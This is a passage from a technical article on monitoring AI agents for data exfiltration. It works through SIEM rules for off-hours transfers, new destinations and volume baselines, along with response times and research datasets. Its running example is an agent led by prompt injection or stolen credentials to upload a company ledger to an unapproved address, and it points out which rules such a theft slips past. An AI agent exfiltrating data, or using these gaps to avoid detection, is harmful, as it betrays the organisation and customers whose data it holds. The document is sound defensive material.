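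Ideally, the agent's software attaches the same session ID to every tool call and the other systems record it, so the SIEM can reliably connect the entries from a session. Without an ID, the SIEM has to group entries by account and time, which could merge the work of several agents that share an account. A missing or late entry can also make the sequence misleading. A rule that waits until the session ends will raise an alert later than a rule on the upload itself.

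### How long the response takes

An analyst who receives the alert has to decide whether the transfer was harmless. This is triage. The analyst might check for a change to the agent's schedule, read its prompts and tool calls, and call the owner named in the alert. In the worst case, the upload's log entry arrives just after a rule has run and has to wait for the next run. The time from the end of the upload to a response is then:

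worst-case time to response = log delay + rule interval + triage time

With a log delay of 10 minutes, a rule that runs hourly and 30 minutes for triage, the total is 100 minutes. But a 100 Mbit/s connection can upload 2,000 MB (16,000 megabits) in 160 seconds.

A faster rule helps only with part of the delay:

| Set-up | Log delay | Rule interval | Triage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rule, analyst responds | 10 min | 60 min | 30 min | 100 min |
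| Rule every minute, analyst responds | 10 min | 1 min | 30 min | 41 min |
| Rule every minute, automatic response | 10 min | 1 min | 0 min | 11 min |

These figures exclude the built-in delays of products such as Sentinel and the time taken to carry out the response. Even without these delays, the fastest set-up takes more than four times as long as the upload.

Thirty minutes for triage is also optimistic at two in the morning. If no analyst starts work until 08:00, the response will come more than six hours after the upload. Vectra AI's *2026 State of Threat Detection* (2026), a security vendor's survey, found that more than half of alerts go unaddressed. AI assistants may shorten the investigation of alerts that analysts do open. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) ran a study with Dropzone AI, which sells such assistants, and reported that analysts who used AI investigated faster and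 more accurately than those working manually.

### What a late alert can still achieve

A company can still prevent further transfers after a late alert. If a thief planned to take 2,000 MB a night for five nights, a response after the first night would prevent 80% of the loss. At 100 Mbit/s, sending 75,000 MB takes 100 minutes, so a company could also stop a larger upload while it was still running, if the firewall logged the traffic in stages rather than only when the connection closed.

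The company can also revoke the agent's credentials, in case a thief has copied them.

Finally, the company can use its logs to establish what data it lost, so that it can decide which customers to warn and which passwords or account numbers to change. But Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, reported in July 2026 that half of the organisations in its survey could not produce a complete audit record of AI data access within one business day.

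### Automated responses and their costs

A SIEM can start a response without waiting for triage. In Sentinel, for example, an alert can start a "playbook", a set of automated steps. For the finance agent, there are three obvious options:

| Response | What it stops | What may continue | Cost if the alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent | New actions by that agent | Use of stolen credentials elsewhere | The agent's legitimate work stops |
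| Revoke its tokens | New access with those tokens | Access through other credentials, or until a service recognises the revocation | Every process that uses the tokens may stop |
| Block the destination | Further transfers to that address through the company's network | Transfers to other addresses or from outside that network | Legitimate transfers to the address fail |

If the fourth destination belongs to the new auditor, who needs the accounts by morning, suspending the agent would delay the audit and could interrupt unrelated payments. Revoking a credential shared by ten agents could stop all ten. If the address belongs to a large file-sharing service, blocking it company-wide could cut off hundreds of employees from the service.

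The benefit of automating the response depends on how much data the thief has yet to take. In the table of delays, automation cuts the response time from 41 minutes to 11. Responding 30 minutes sooner prevents no loss from a single 160-second upload, but it prevents the loss of up to 22,500 MB if a transfer continues at full speed. A sensible first step is therefore to block only this agent's access to this one destination, since an analyst can easily undo the block and the agent can continue its other work. Suspending the agent automatically makes more sense if it has access to far more data than it has already sent.

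The company has to build and test these controls before it needs them. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report*, based on 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026, found that 30% had formally deployed an AI "kill switch".

### Blocking the first transfer

To stop the first upload, a company needs a control that checks the transfer before the data leaves. A gateway that lets the finance agent connect only to its three approved addresses would have blocked the upload without any log analysis. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can also block a transfer when it detects sensitive content.

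DLP often acts too late. *DLP in the AI Era* (Cloud Security Alliance, October 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Of those who had experienced data loss, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left the organisation. DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, which also quotes the report's description of DLP as mostly a "detection and post-event forensics tool".

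The alliance partnered on the survey with Jazz, which sells an AI-based alternative to traditional DLP and so benefits from poor results for existing products. The question may also understate how often DLP works. A company whose software blocked every attempt might say it had never experienced data loss, which would exclude it from the 16% calculation. And the figure covers all kinds of data loss, so it doesn't measure how often DLP stops an AI agent.

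## Bulk transfers at unusual hours

The off-hours rule joins a condition on the time of a transfer with a floor on its volume. For a clerk who works from 09:00 to 17:00, with an invented floor of 500 MB, the rule might look like this:

```
off_hours = the local time is before 09:00 or after 17:00,
            or the day is a weekend or public holiday

large     = the account sent more than 500 MB
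            in the last 60 minutes

if off_hours and large:
    raise an alert
```

The time condition alone would raise an alert whenever the clerk answered an email after dinner, and the volume condition alone would do so whenever the clerk uploaded a training video. Requiring both triggers far fewer alerts, because most people do their bulk work during the day. The rule suits human insiders for the same reason, and also because someone who wants to copy files unseen may wait until colleagues have gone home.

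### Time zones, holidays and night work

Many cloud logs record times in UTC. An upload at 22:30 UTC happens at 08:30 the next morning in Brisbane. If a London company applied London hours to an employee in Brisbane, the rule would treat most of their working day as night. Each identity therefore needs its own time zone, including any daylight-saving changes. The SIEM shouldn't simply take the time zone from the latest sign-in, because a thief signing in from another continent could then transfer data during working hours there without triggering the rule.

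The rule also has to use the public holidays where the employee is located. For month-end work, the company can raise the minimum transfer size that triggers an alert for the finance team on those evenings, which keeps some protection in place when the accounts are most complete. For on-call staff, the SIEM can check the rota and look for an incident ticket, which an engineer restoring a backup at 03:00 during an outage should have.

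Every exception gives a thief who controls the exempt account more hours to work. Exceptions should therefore cover named people and expire on a set date.

### When people steal data

The security company Sophos (2026) reported that 79% of data exfiltration actions and 88% of ransomware deployments in the incidents it handled took place outside business hours. The report covered 661 cases in 70 countries from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). The exfiltration figure is uncertain because MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), an early copy of the announcement, gives 65%.

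Neither figure shows that data thieves prefer the night. A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours outside business hours, so 76% of thefts would happen then if thieves chose their times at random. The ransomware figure is more clearly above 76%, but the comparison depends on how Sophos defines business hours.

The off-hours rule can work even if thieves have no preference about when they steal. Suppose only 5% of a company's legitimate bulk transfers happen outside business hours. A theft at a random time would then be about 15 times as likely as a legitimate transfer to happen outside business hours.

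Sophos's cases mostly involve outside attackers. Evidence about insiders is less favourable to the rule. It comes from the CERT Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which keeps a database of real cases. InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a chapter from a book on those cases, reports that people who steal intellectual property usually do it at work during normal business hours, and that they take information they already use in their jobs. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2011) report the same of insider fraud.

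The database includes only discovered thefts, and these findings are more than a decade old, but they suggest that the rule is better at catching an outsider using a clerk's password than a clerk stealing data.

### The 2011 rule for departing employees

The same chapter reports that most insiders who steal intellectual property do so as they leave the organisation. Hanley and Montelibano (2011), in *Insider Threat Control*, a technical note from the CERT centre, turned that pattern into a rule for centralised logs. The database then held more than 600 cases, including 86 thefts of intellectual property, and many of those thieves took at least some of the material in their last 30 days. The rule, which the note implements in Splunk, raises an alert when four conditions hold:

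- the sender of an email is a departing employee
- the message is from the last 30 days
- the recipient is outside the organisation
- the total sent in a day exceeds a threshold

The example threshold is 50,000 bytes, which the note calls "somewhat arbitrary". The finance agent's 2,000 MB upload was 40,000 times that size. Such a low threshold is practical only because the rule covers so few people. Hanley and Montelibano warn that applying it to everyone would produce many false positives.

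An engineer who copies the rule should check two details. First, the query finds departing employees through the log entry that appears when an administrator disables an account, which may be after the person has left. The note also shows how to list accounts due to expire within 30 days, so the company can monitor employees before they leave. Second, the outline of the rule adds up bytes by day, but the printed query has no step that does this and appears to test each message separately.

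The note mentions remote access outside working hours as a characteristic of the attack, but its query doesn't check the hour. It gives no detection or false positive rate. Its main lesson is that knowing which employees are about to leave can be more useful than knowing when a transfer happened. A company with AI agents could extend the watch list to any agent that a departing employee can instruct, since the employee might have the agent copy the data.

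### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely publish logs of real thefts, so researchers often test detectors on simulated ones. The CERT insider-threat dataset, which Carnegie Mellon produced with the company ExactData for DARPA, the US military's research agency, is the most widely used. It simulates 500 days of log-ins, web visits, emails and file copies at a large organisation. Its main versions differ greatly in how common insiders are:

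| Version | Users | Insiders | Insiders as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

Malicious actions are rare even in version 4.2, which has the highest share of insiders. *Insight-LLM* (2025), a paper on a detector that uses a language model, counts 7,316 abnormal activities among 32,770,222 in that version, or about one in 4,500.

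One scenario in version 6.2 closely matches the off-hours rule. The survey *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) describes it as a user who has never worked after hours or used a removable drive, but begins doing both and uploads data to wikileaks.org. The other scenarios do not depend on the time of day. They include an employee who emails files to a home address over three months and another who uploads documents to Dropbox after a round of layoffs.

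*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that applied machine learning to the CERT dataset. Nearly half used version 4.2, and less than a quarter used version 6.2. The review found that results on version 4.2 are often inflated and do not carry over to workplaces where insiders are rare. For example, a detector that catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 63 insiders and about 9 innocent users on version 4.2, but 4 or 5 insiders and about 40 innocent users on version 6.2.

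Researchers have a practical reason to choose the easier version, 4.2, because version 6.2 has only one example of each scenario, which is too few to learn from. *Predicting Malicious Insider Threat Scenarios Using Organizational Data and a Heterogeneous Stack-Classifier* (2019) used version 4.2 for this reason and trained a separate model for each scenario, including the after-hours one.

Filtering can also make insider activity less rare in the data. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) kept only the periods that contained insider activity. This left its training data from version 6.2 with 339 malicious sequences and 172,970 normal ones, so about one sequence in 500 was malicious.

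In their review, Jurišić and Tomičić found that the choice of features, such as daily counts of emails or file copies, affects results more than the complexity of the model. But studies divide the data so differently that they could not establish which method is best. Few studies report how long detection takes or how many alerts an analyst must read to find one insider, and a security team would need both numbers to choose a rule.

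### What simulated insiders cannot show

The dataset's designers made after-hours activity a clue, so a detector that finds the after-hours thief has found a pattern they put there. *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, the documentation for version 4.2, describes after-hours log-ins as "intended to be significant". Each simulated user has a regular start time and length of day, with a little variation, and most never log in after hours.

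In *Bridging the Gap*, their 2013 paper on the dataset, Glasser and Lindauer explain that synthetic data can confirm that software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, for example, but not that heavy users are more likely to be thieves. They chose most of the parameters "largely ad hoc" because they had no comparable real data, and the simulated logs turned out much cleaner than real ones.

Researchers can only partly test the off-hours rule on version 4.2, because its web log has no byte counts and its record of file copies has no file sizes. They can test the time condition but have to count files or visits instead of measuring volume.

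In the later paper *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional thefts into records of real users' activity. This made the harmless background activity more realistic, but the thieves still behave as the researchers imagine.

Glasser and Lindauer wrote that insider threats are about "the actions of humans and not machines". Their simulated employees go home in the evening, so a detector that does well on their data may not do well on a program that starts work at 02:00.

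### The finance agent's own schedule

Since the finance agent works at night, its off-hours rule should follow the agent's own schedule instead of office hours.

If the company has a complete record of scheduled jobs, the rule can read the expected times from it. Otherwise the SIEM can learn them by dividing the week into 168 one-hour bins and counting how many past runs started in each. Counting runs works better than counting log entries because a single busy run might write thousands of entries.

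Over 12 weeks the finance agent ran 60 times, 12 times in each of five bins (Monday to Friday at 02:00). The other 163 bins are empty. The simplest estimate of a bin's probability is its share of past runs, but that would make a run in an empty bin impossible. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one imaginary run to every bin:

probability = (past runs in the bin + 1) / (60 + 168)

The SIEM can turn the probability into a surprise score, in bits:

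surprise = −log₂(probability)

Each extra bit means that the estimated probability is half as large. The finance agent's scores are:

| Start of run | Past runs in the bin | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:00 | 12 | 13/228, or 5.7% | 4.1 bits |
| Tuesday 03:00 | 0 | 1/228, or 0.4% | 7.8 bits |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 0 | 1/228, or 0.4% | 7.8 bits |
| Saturday 02:00 | 0 | 1/228, or 0.4% | 7.8 bits |

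With a threshold of 6 bits, the usual nightly run passes, but a run on Tuesday afternoon triggers the time condition because daytime runs are unusual for this agent. Someone may be using its credentials by hand, or an engineer may be repeating a job that failed overnight.

The theft in the running example still passes, because the agent uploads the 2,000 MB at its usual hour.

The table also shows that a run starting an hour late gets the same score as one starting in the middle of the afternoon, because the calculation treats neighbouring bins as unrelated. Counting the hours on either side of a usual bin as partly used would reduce false positives from late runs. Monthly jobs need a separate calendar, since the last working day of the month falls on different weekdays.

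Clock changes can cause a burst of alerts if the scheduler follows local time but the SIEM uses UTC. When the clocks change, every run moves into an empty bin. If the SIEM keeps a rolling 12-week history, a new bin's score stays above 6 bits until the bin holds three runs, so the time condition would be true for 15 nightly runs over three weeks. Using local time in both systems prevents this.

The scores are useful for ranking runs, but the probabilities behind them are not reliable estimates. The 163 empty bins have a combined probability of 71%, which implies that the agent's next run will probably start at an hour it has never used. Adding 0.01 to each bin instead of 1 gives scores of 2.4 bits for a usual bin and 12.6 for an empty one. This keeps the order the same, but the threshold would have to change.

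### Agents used on demand

An agent that answers questions from staff around the world has no schedule to learn. If it also has 60 past runs, each in a different bin, a used bin has a probability of 2/228 and scores 6.8 bits, while an empty bin still scores 7.8, so every run exceeds the 6-bit threshold.

More history does not help. With 1,680 runs spread evenly, ten to a bin, every bin has a probability of 11/1,848, or 1/168, which gives every run a score of 7.4 bits. Any threshold therefore flags either all the runs or none.

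The company could instead subtract an agent's average score from the score of each new run. The finance agent's afternoon run would be 3.7 bits above its average, while every run of the evenly used agent would be exactly average. This stops the false alerts about the evenly used agent, but the hour then provides no evidence about it. The schedule rule may still work for an agent that only one office uses, because its runs will cluster in that office's working day.

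### Activity while the user is absent

When an agent works for one person, the SIEM can check whether that person is working. If R. Patel is on leave and hasn't unlocked a computer for two days, a 2,000 MB upload by Patel's agent should trigger an alert, even at 11:00 on a Wednesday.

When the agent signs in under Patel's account, those sign-ins can make Patel appear present. The rule therefore needs evidence that the agent doesn't create, such as a screen unlock or a door badge. Records of leave also help, but they are personal data. Hanley and Montelibano advise involving human resources and legal staff before this kind of targeted monitoring.

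Agents often run for legitimate reasons while their users are away, because people start long jobs before going home and some set up agents to keep working in their absence. The rule could allow a job to run for, say, eight hours after the user's last activity and exempt jobs the user scheduled in advance. It would still miss a prompt injection that takes effect while the user is active.

### Activity with no matching task

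The company can also require every bulk transfer to have a recorded reason:

```
for each transfer of more than 500 MB by an agent:

    look for a scheduled job, user request or open ticket
        that names this agent
        and was active at the time of the transfer

    if there is none:
        raise an alert
```

This version works at any hour, so it suits agents used on demand. It works best against stolen credentials. If a thief signs in as the finance agent on a Sunday, the scheduler will have no job that matches the transfer. Matching on a run ID is safer than matching on time alone, which could link a thief's upload to a genuine job running at the same time.

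Prompt injection is harder to catch this way, because the agent usually has a genuine task when it reads the injected text. The nightly upload to the fourth destination would match the nightly job. A more detailed job record, listing the payment records and their three recipients, would let the SIEM flag the ledger and the fourth address as unlisted. A vague ticket, such as "send the auditors what they need", would not allow this check.

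The rule also depends on people recording their requests. If staff ask for files in a chat that the SIEM doesn't collect, legitimate transfers will raise alerts. The agent should not be able to create or edit the tickets that justify its transfers, since a compromised agent could otherwise invent a reason for them.

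## Transfers to new destinations

For the new-destination rule, the SIEM keeps a set of the destinations that each identity used during a look-back period, and raises an alert when the identity sends data anywhere else. With an hourly schedule and a look-back of 12 weeks, the rule for the finance agent might look like this:

```
recent = destinations the finance agent sent data to
         in the last 60 minutes

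known  = destinations the finance agent sent data to
         in the 12 weeks before that

for each destination in recent:
    if it is not in known:
        raise an alert
```

The agent has sent files to the same three addresses for 12 weeks, so `known` has three entries and the upload to the fourth address raises an alert. The rule doesn't depend on volume, so it would also have caught a 2 MB file, which would be hard to notice against the agent's usual 410 MB.

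Some SIEMs have a built-in rule type for this test. *New terms rules*, documentation from the SIEM vendor Elastic, describes a rule that raises an alert only if a value has not appeared in a chosen history window. An engineer can select up to three fields, and the rule then alerts on new combinations of their values. The agent's name should be one of the fields, so that each agent has its own destination history.

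The rule normally fires only once per destination. By the following night, the first upload is part of the history, so the fourth address counts as known even if nobody read the alert. The company can prevent this by adding a destination to the known set only after a person approves it. The history also needs the same filter as the current check. If it includes failed connections, for example, one of those could make an address known before the agent has sent any data there.

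### How far back to look

A short look-back makes infrequent destinations look new. Suppose a payroll agent sends files to a pension provider about once a month, at irregular intervals. If the transfers are independent and happen every *m* days on average, the chance that a look-back of *W* days contains none of them is:

chance of a false alarm = e^(−W/m)

With *m* at 30 days, the results are:

| Look-back | Chance that a genuine transfer looks new | False alarms per year |
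|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 79% | 9.6 |
| 14 days | 63% | 7.6 |
| 30 days | 37% | 4.5 |
| 90 days | 5% | 0.6 |

Elastic suggests a history window of 7 to 30 days for general use and 30 to 90 days for detecting truly rare first appearances, though longer windows slow queries. It advises starting with a long window and shortening it later. A long window also weakens security, because a contractor the company stopped using 80 days ago would still count as a known destination under a 90-day window.

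### What counts as one destination

The engineer also has to choose which field identifies a destination. A narrow field such as an address produces more false alarms, and a broad one such as a country misses more thefts.

| Key | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A supplier moves to a new server | Another customer's site at the same address |
| Full domain name | A service generates a new subdomain for each upload | Another customer's account at the same domain |
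| Network or hosting provider | A supplier changes provider | A thief's server at a provider the agent already uses |
| Country | A cloud service routes an upload abroad | Any thief with a server in a familiar country |
| Cloud account or tenant | A partner opens a second account | A thief who controls a known account |
| Storage bucket | A job creates a new bucket for each month | A known bucket that someone has opened to the public |
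| Email recipient | A supplier hires a new bookkeeper | A known recipient whose mailbox a thief controls |
| Internal host | The company replaces a server | Data in a shared folder on a familiar server |

For email, a rule can check whether the recipient's full address is new or only the domain. Checking only the domain avoids an alert when a supplier hires a new bookkeeper, but it also misses email to any stranger with an account at a popular email provider. One rule from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, which the vendor rates "informational" in severity, looks for a recipient's domain that nobody in the organisation has emailed in the last 30 days. Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration Activity to an Unusual Region* (2023) describes a low-severity machine-learning rule based on geography.

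The finance agent has three stable partners, so its rule can use a narrow key and still produce few false alarms. An engineer can also store several keys, such as address, domain and country, and use them to rank alerts. A new address at a new domain in a new country should be reviewed sooner than a new address at a familiar supplier's domain, which is usually routine maintenance.

### Destinations that nobody else uses

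A second test is how rare the destination is across the organisation. The SIEM counts how many identities have sent data to it during the look-back period. If the fourth address is new to the finance agent but 400 employees use it, it probably belongs to a common service. That explanation is much weaker if nobody in the company has ever used the address.

According to Microsoft, Sentinel's UEBA compares an entity with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation. A peer comparison could show that other finance agents already send files to a new auditor.

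A destination's popularity is useful for ranking alerts but is a poor reason to suppress them. Anyone can open an account at a popular file-sharing site, and the finance agent has no ordinary reason to use such a site. If an agent has a short, fixed list of destinations, a transfer to a new one should raise an alert even if the new destination is popular.

### 145,000 new destinations a day

The system in *Beehive* (Yen, Oprea and colleagues, 2013) applied both tests to logs from EMC, a technology company whose SIEM collected about 1.4 billion log messages a day. The researchers expected the number of new destinations to fall as the history grew. But even after a month, when the history held 4.3 million destinations, 30% to 40% of the destinations that EMC's computers contacted each day, or about 145,000, were new to the whole company.

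Most of the new destinations were content delivery networks (servers that hold copies of websites' files), cloud services with random subdomains, or addresses belonging to companies such as Google and Facebook. The researchers dropped destinations that more than 100 of EMC's computers had contacted in a training week, which cut the logs to process from 300 million a day to 80 million. They also "folded" domains, so that `a17.files.example` and `b92.files.example` both became `files.example`. After these and some smaller changes, about 28,000 new destinations a day remained.

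No security team could investigate 28,000 alerts a day, so Beehive didn't raise one for each new destination. It described each computer's day with 15 numbers, grouped similar computers together and reported the outliers. Four of the numbers concerned destinations:

- how many new destinations the computer contacted
- how many of those it reached without a link from a popular site
- how many unpopular destinations were bare network addresses with no domain name
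- what share of its unpopular destinations were bare addresses

The other 11 covered new software, sites that the company's proxy blocked or questioned, and bursts of connections.

Over two weeks in April and May 2013, Beehive reported 784 incidents, about 56 a day, from the 27,000 to 35,000 computers active on a weekday. The researchers and EMC's security staff investigated them by hand. About 25% involved malware or activity that remained suspicious after a first review, 39% were violations of company policy such as video streaming and gaming, and 35% came from unrecognised software or services. EMC's existing tools had detected only eight of the 784. Counting new destinations was especially useful for finding malware that contacts long lists of machine-generated domains.

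These results give little evidence of how well the new-destination rule would catch data theft. None of the 15 numbers measured bytes sent, and data theft wasn't one of the incident categories. Yen and colleagues also had no list of all the infected computers, so they couldn't calculate how many Beehive missed. The study does show how quickly new destinations accumulate when people browse the web freely.

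### The finance agent and a browsing agent

After the finance agent's first deliveries, its rule should raise no alerts for the rest of the 12 weeks, so any alert during that time is worth a phone call.

Suppose the company also has an agent that researches suppliers on the web and visits 200 domains each weekday. If 30% of them are new to it, the low end of the range at EMC, the same rule would raise 60 alerts a day, or 3,600 in 12 weeks. An analyst would be unlikely to find a single theft among them.

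The vendor Elastic also treats unusual web destinations as weak evidence. Its *Unusual Network Destination Domain Name* (2020) describes a machine-learning rule for domains that are unusual on a customer's network. The rule has low severity and a risk score of 21, compared with 47 for the sample new-terms rules in Elastic's documentation. Known false positives include rarely visited technical support pages, a user's first visit to a site, and web applications that generate a different address for each transaction. Elastic suggests excluding such domains. For each alert, it advises checking whether the domain is newly registered and how often and how much the computer communicates with it.

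The browsing agent needs a narrower rule. It usually sends very little data when it reads a web page, so the rule could apply only to new domains that receive more than, say, 5 MB from the agent in a day. This would exclude most browsing and still detect a bulk upload, but it would miss small leaks. Another option, closer to Beehive's, is to count new domains per day and raise an alert when the count is far above the agent's usual level.

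It also helps to use separate agents for reading the ledger and browsing the web. If the browsing agent can't read the ledger, a visit to an unfamiliar website puts much less data at risk. An agent that both reads confidential files and browses freely is the hardest to monitor with this rule.

### New agents with no history

When an agent first starts running, every destination is new. Some published detection rules raise an alert for each one, while others stay off until they have enough data.

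CrowdStrike's *Detect Data Exfiltration Techniques with Falcon Next-Gen SIEM* includes a query that compares remote logins with a seven-day baseline for each pair of user and server. If a pair isn't in the baseline, the query sets its threshold to zero, so a single login raises an alert. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *Uncommon URL domain(s) in your organization detected in email* (2026) lists a 14-day activation period and a 30-day training period for a rule about links in email. That rule presumably raises no alerts in its first two weeks.

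Training on live activity is also risky. If someone compromises the finance agent before its first run, the SIEM could learn the thief's address as part of the agent's normal behaviour.

For an agent with a narrow task, the company can avoid most of this by having the owner list the intended destinations before the agent goes live. The rule then works from the first night and raises an alert for any destination not on the list. An agent built from an existing template could use the history of others that do the same work, although any mistakes in that history would carry over. Reviewing every new destination by hand for the first month is also practical for the finance agent, which would produce three alerts, but unworkable for the browsing agent.

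### Ownership rules and Google's agent detectors

An ownership rule asks whether the destination belongs to the organisation, regardless of what the agent has done before. It needs no history, so it works for new agents. It also behaves differently from a first-seen rule in ordinary use:

| Transfer | First-seen rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly file to the accountant's own storage | No alert after the first night | Alert every night unless the company adds an exception |
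| First copy to a new bucket the company owns | Alert | No alert |
| First copy to a stranger's bucket | Alert | Alert |
| Second copy to the same stranger's bucket | No alert, unless the destination still needs approval | Alert |

Google Cloud offers five detectors of this kind for agents on Agent Runtime. They cover exports from BigQuery and Cloud SQL, Google's relational database service. One of them also uses VPC Service Controls, a Google product that blocks transfers across a perimeter around chosen cloud resources.

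| What the agent does | Log | Default severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves BigQuery data in a table outside the organisation | BigQuery data-access log | High | Preview |
| Exports Cloud SQL data to a bucket outside the organisation | Cloud SQL data-access logs | High | Preview |
| Exports Cloud SQL data to the organisation's own bucket, which is open to the public | Cloud SQL data-access logs | High | Preview |
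| Extracts BigQuery data to an outside or public bucket | BigQuery data-access log | Low | Preview |
| Tries to access BigQuery data across a perimeter | BigQuery data-access log | Low | Preview |

The detectors are on by default, but the Cloud SQL ones can't work until the customer turns on the logs they read.

The public-bucket detector catches exports that an ownership test alone would miss, such as the finance agent exporting the ledger to a bucket that the company owns but anyone on the internet can read. Google Cloud's sample alert marks such a bucket as `PUBLICLY_ACCESSIBLE`. Google Cloud uses `EXTERNAL_TO_ORGANIZATION` for a bucket owned by someone outside the company.

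Google rates both perimeter violations and BigQuery extractions as Low severity. The rating is understandable for perimeter violations, because in Google Cloud's general BigQuery detector, which has the same split between High and Low, Low means that the perimeter blocked the attempt. But extractions are also rated Low, even though the data may have reached a stranger's bucket. A company that forwards only High alerts to its analysts would alert them to a Cloud SQL export to that bucket but not to a BigQuery export, so it should raise extraction alerts to High. Analysts should also review blocked attempts, because an agent that tries to copy the ledger outside may succeed by another route.

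According to Google Cloud, the external-table alert lists the agent, the source and destination tables and their projects, and the database query. For Cloud SQL, the alert shows whether the agent exported a whole database server, some of its databases or tables, or only the results of a query. The sample alerts have no byte count, so an analyst would have to find the volume of data elsewhere.

Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes* announced a preview of threat detection for agents in November 2025 and added more agent findings, also in preview, in April 2026. Google Cloud still marked all five detectors as previews in June, and an August list still included them. According to Google Cloud's *Deprecations and shut down features*, the company's deprecation policy doesn't cover detectors, so Google can shut down any detector it considers redundant or no longer relevant.

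These detectors only detect exports that Google's database services carry out, so they would miss the upload in the running example if the agent first read the ledger and then sent it over the web to the fourth address. To catch that upload, the company would need to run the first-seen rule on its file-transfer or network logs.

### New pairs of internal systems

The first-seen test can also detect lateral data movement if its key combines the agent, the system it reads from and the system it writes to. On a normal night, the finance agent copies payment records from the payments database to its working folder. If it copies the payroll table from the payroll database to the same folder on Monday, the combination is new, even though the agent has written to that folder before.

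Source-destination pairs are useful because an agent with a fixed job uses very few of them. A company with 50 internal systems has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible pairs, counting each direction separately. If the finance agent normally uses four, almost any copy outside its normal work will use a new pair.

Matching a transfer's source to its destination in the logs can be difficult. When BigQuery copies one table to another, a single job record includes both. In other cases, the SIEM has to join a read from one system with a later write to another. If an agent reads five systems before writing to one, the join produces five source-destination pairs, even if the agent copied data from only one system. A shared session ID helps, but an analyst may still need to check which data the agent copied.

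Some published rules detect a related activity, new sign-ins. One of Elastic's examples raises an alert when a user signs in to a host for the first time in 14 days, even if the user and host have each appeared separately. CrowdStrike's login query, with its zero threshold for unseen pairs, has a similar effect. An engineer would need to add a condition on reads or volume to either rule to detect data movement. A query on the sharing site KQL Search is closer to how agents work. It runs every hour and reports any target that an agent's connectors (its links to other systems) have used in the last hour but not in the previous 14 days.

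Google Cloud also detects when an agent makes an unauthorised call to another project, and again rates the finding as low severity. Such a call could be an early sign of lateral movement, or just a mistake in the agent's settings.

Planned changes cause most of the predictable false alarms. A database migration can create dozens of new pairs in one evening, and cloud systems often replace servers automatically under new names. Identifying each system by its role, such as "payroll database", instead of its server name prevents an alert each time a replacement starts. Before a migration, the company can approve the expected pairs, then remove the old ones afterwards.

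### Unknown accounts at approved services

The main weakness of the new-destination rule is that one approved service can host thousands of unrelated customers. Suppose the finance agent sends a file to the accountant's account at `files.example` every night. A thief opens an account there too. If the agent then uploads the ledger to the thief's account, a rule with the domain as its key finds nothing new:

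| Upload | Domain | Account | Rule on domain | Rule on domain and account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | `files.example` | accountant-uk | No alert | No alert |
| Tuesday | `files.example` | user-48213 | No alert | Alert |

The address, network and country may be the same on both nights. Rarity doesn't help either, since the service is popular.

Real attackers have used such accounts. CrowdStrike describes how the criminal group it calls Scattered Spider copied data to a bucket the group controlled in S3, Amazon's storage service. At a company that uses S3 every day, traffic to Amazon would look routine. Domain folding can make this worse, because S3 addresses often begin with the bucket's name, and folding them to Amazon's domain would remove the name that distinguishes the company's bucket from the thief's.

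The remedy is to log the account, tenant or bucket as well as the domain, and to include that identifier in the rule's key. Network flow logs don't contain it. A proxy can record it if the company decrypts the traffic and the service puts the account in the request. The agent's own log may also include it in the upload tool's arguments. CrowdStrike lists related ready-made rules that check Amazon's audit log for attempts to replicate a bucket to an outside account or to change a bucket's policy to give an outside account access.

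Restricting the account is stronger than logging it, because a restriction can stop the first upload. *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) describes an attacker who tells an agent to copy a BigQuery dataset directly into an unauthorised project. The network firewall detects only ordinary encrypted traffic to BigQuery, and the permission system finds that the account is authorised. VPC Service Controls denies the request because the destination project is outside the company's perimeter. The cloud provider has to supply this check, because the copy runs on the provider's servers.

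Google announced in June 2026 that customers can name individual agents in these perimeter rules. A company could allow the finance agent to send data to the accountant's project without giving the browsing agent the same exception. The rules can also distinguish between tools. In Bhangale's example, an agent may read from a company's Google Workspace but may not send email from it.

Bhangale, a product manager at Google Cloud, overstates the perimeter's protection by calling it an "absolute guardrail against exfiltration", and gives no test results. The perimeter covers only the Google services that the customer puts inside it, so an upload to `files.example` needs a separate control, such as a proxy that permits only the accountant's account. Someone also has to keep the list of permitted accounts up to date, or the new auditor's first delivery will fail. If a thief takes over the accountant's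 account, the rule will not flag the upload and the restriction will not block it.

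## Volumes above a baseline

To apply the volume-baseline rule, the SIEM needs a volume for each past run and a formula that turns those volumes into a limit. In its last ten runs, which cover two working weeks, the finance agent sent these amounts in MB:

410, 395, 430, 405, 420, 400, 415, 425, 390, 410

Every run is within 20 MB of 410 MB, so almost any formula would flag an upload of 2,000 MB. The choice of formula matters more when the theft is small or when the history already contains a theft.

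### What to count

Bytes are the obvious measure, but some logs lack them, and other counts suit some agents better.

| Measure | Where it works well | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | Uploads and file transfers | Compressed data looks smaller |
| Rows read | Database queries and exports | A row can hold a surname or a whole contract |
| Files opened | Document stores, and logs with no byte counts | One file can hold the entire ledger |
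| Calls made | Agents that fetch records one at a time | One call can return a whole table |
| Upload share | Agents that mostly download | A high share can be a tiny amount of data |

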